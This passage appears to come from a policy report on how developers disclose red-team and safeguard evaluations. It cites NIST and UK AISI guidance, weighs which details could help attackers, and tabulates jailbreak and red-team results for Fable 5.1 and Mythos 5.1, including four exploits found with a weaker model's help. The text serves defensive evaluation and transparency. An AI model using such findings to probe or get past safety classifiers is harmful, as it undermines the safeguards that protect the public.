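The same draft says developers should judge whether the effort was enough by comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. If the team has less, developers can compensate by giving it extra access or splitting a hard task into parts. For example, if a criminal group could spend six months on an attack and the red team has two weeks, the developer might show the team the classifiers' verdicts. The draft also suggests repeating the red teaming when a developer adds safeguards in response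 to the findings.

The US institute has since changed its name twice, and NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its newer guidance covers other kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on benchmarks. Another NIST draft, about measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

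UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes five steps for developers: state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. In the first step, the developer also names the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions about them, so readers can judge red-team effort against those attackers. A 74-hour search is fairly strong evidence about a hobbyist with a free weekend but weak evidence about a state agency. For the third step, the institute wants outside parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer gathered.

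Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company complies with the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the framework, outside evaluators test versions of a model with and without its harmlessness training, and their findings contribute to the decision to launch.

### Details that could help attackers

Developers have a fair reason to withhold some of this information. A list of methods the testers didn't try would give attackers ideas, and a description of the feedback the testers used might show how to probe a classifier.

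Publishing most details of red-team effort carries little risk. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that three people searched for 74 hours and stopped when their contract ended. The sensitive details can go into a fuller version of the report for regulators and outside evaluators, while the public version names only the general type of method. Timm and colleagues published shortened transcripts of successful jailbreaks and sent the complete ones privately to the companies affected.

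Official guidance supports publishing some details and sharing others privately. The US AI Safety Institute recommends publishing as much about evaluations as possible without endangering public safety, and sharing more detail with other developers and organisations where appropriate. UK AISI suggests that developers show their full justification to relevant third parties and publish a version that they may redact. Some companies already have a way to share details privately. OpenAI's voluntary agreements with the US and UK institutes have included joint red teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse.

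The public can't check private reports. An outside evaluator who has read the full version could partly make up for this by publishing a short statement on whether the public summary is fair and whether it leaves out anything important.

### The four results side by side

A system card could present its four kinds of result in a table like the one below, which uses the published figures for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The table has no total, and the red-team hours appear below the result of the search to describe how the testers got it.

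| | Capability classification | Violation rate | Jailbreak success rate | Red-team search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | CB-1, below CB-2 | 5.33% on the API, 0.47% on claude.ai | 0 of 100 harmful queries, 2 of 100 dual-use queries | No universal jailbreak; four exploits made with a weaker model's help |
| Cases or effort | Expert exercises, trials with people and automated tests | Harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages | 200 queries from an automated attacker | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests |
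| System | Mythos 5.1, and in part an earlier snapshot without safeguards | The model without its production safeguards | Fable 5.1 with its safeguards | Fable 5.1 with its safeguards |
| Who judged | Anthropic | Anthropic, with deliberately strict grading | Not stated | Trajectory Labs, then Anthropic |
| Still missing | The tests' chance of detecting a CB-2 model | The share of real requests that are harmful | The number of attempts per query | Access, team size and skill, stopping rule, time of each find |

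To compare Fable 5.1 with another model, a reader would put the same column from each model's table side by side. If one violation rate comes from the API and the other from a consumer site, the reader can see the mismatch before subtracting one percentage from the other.
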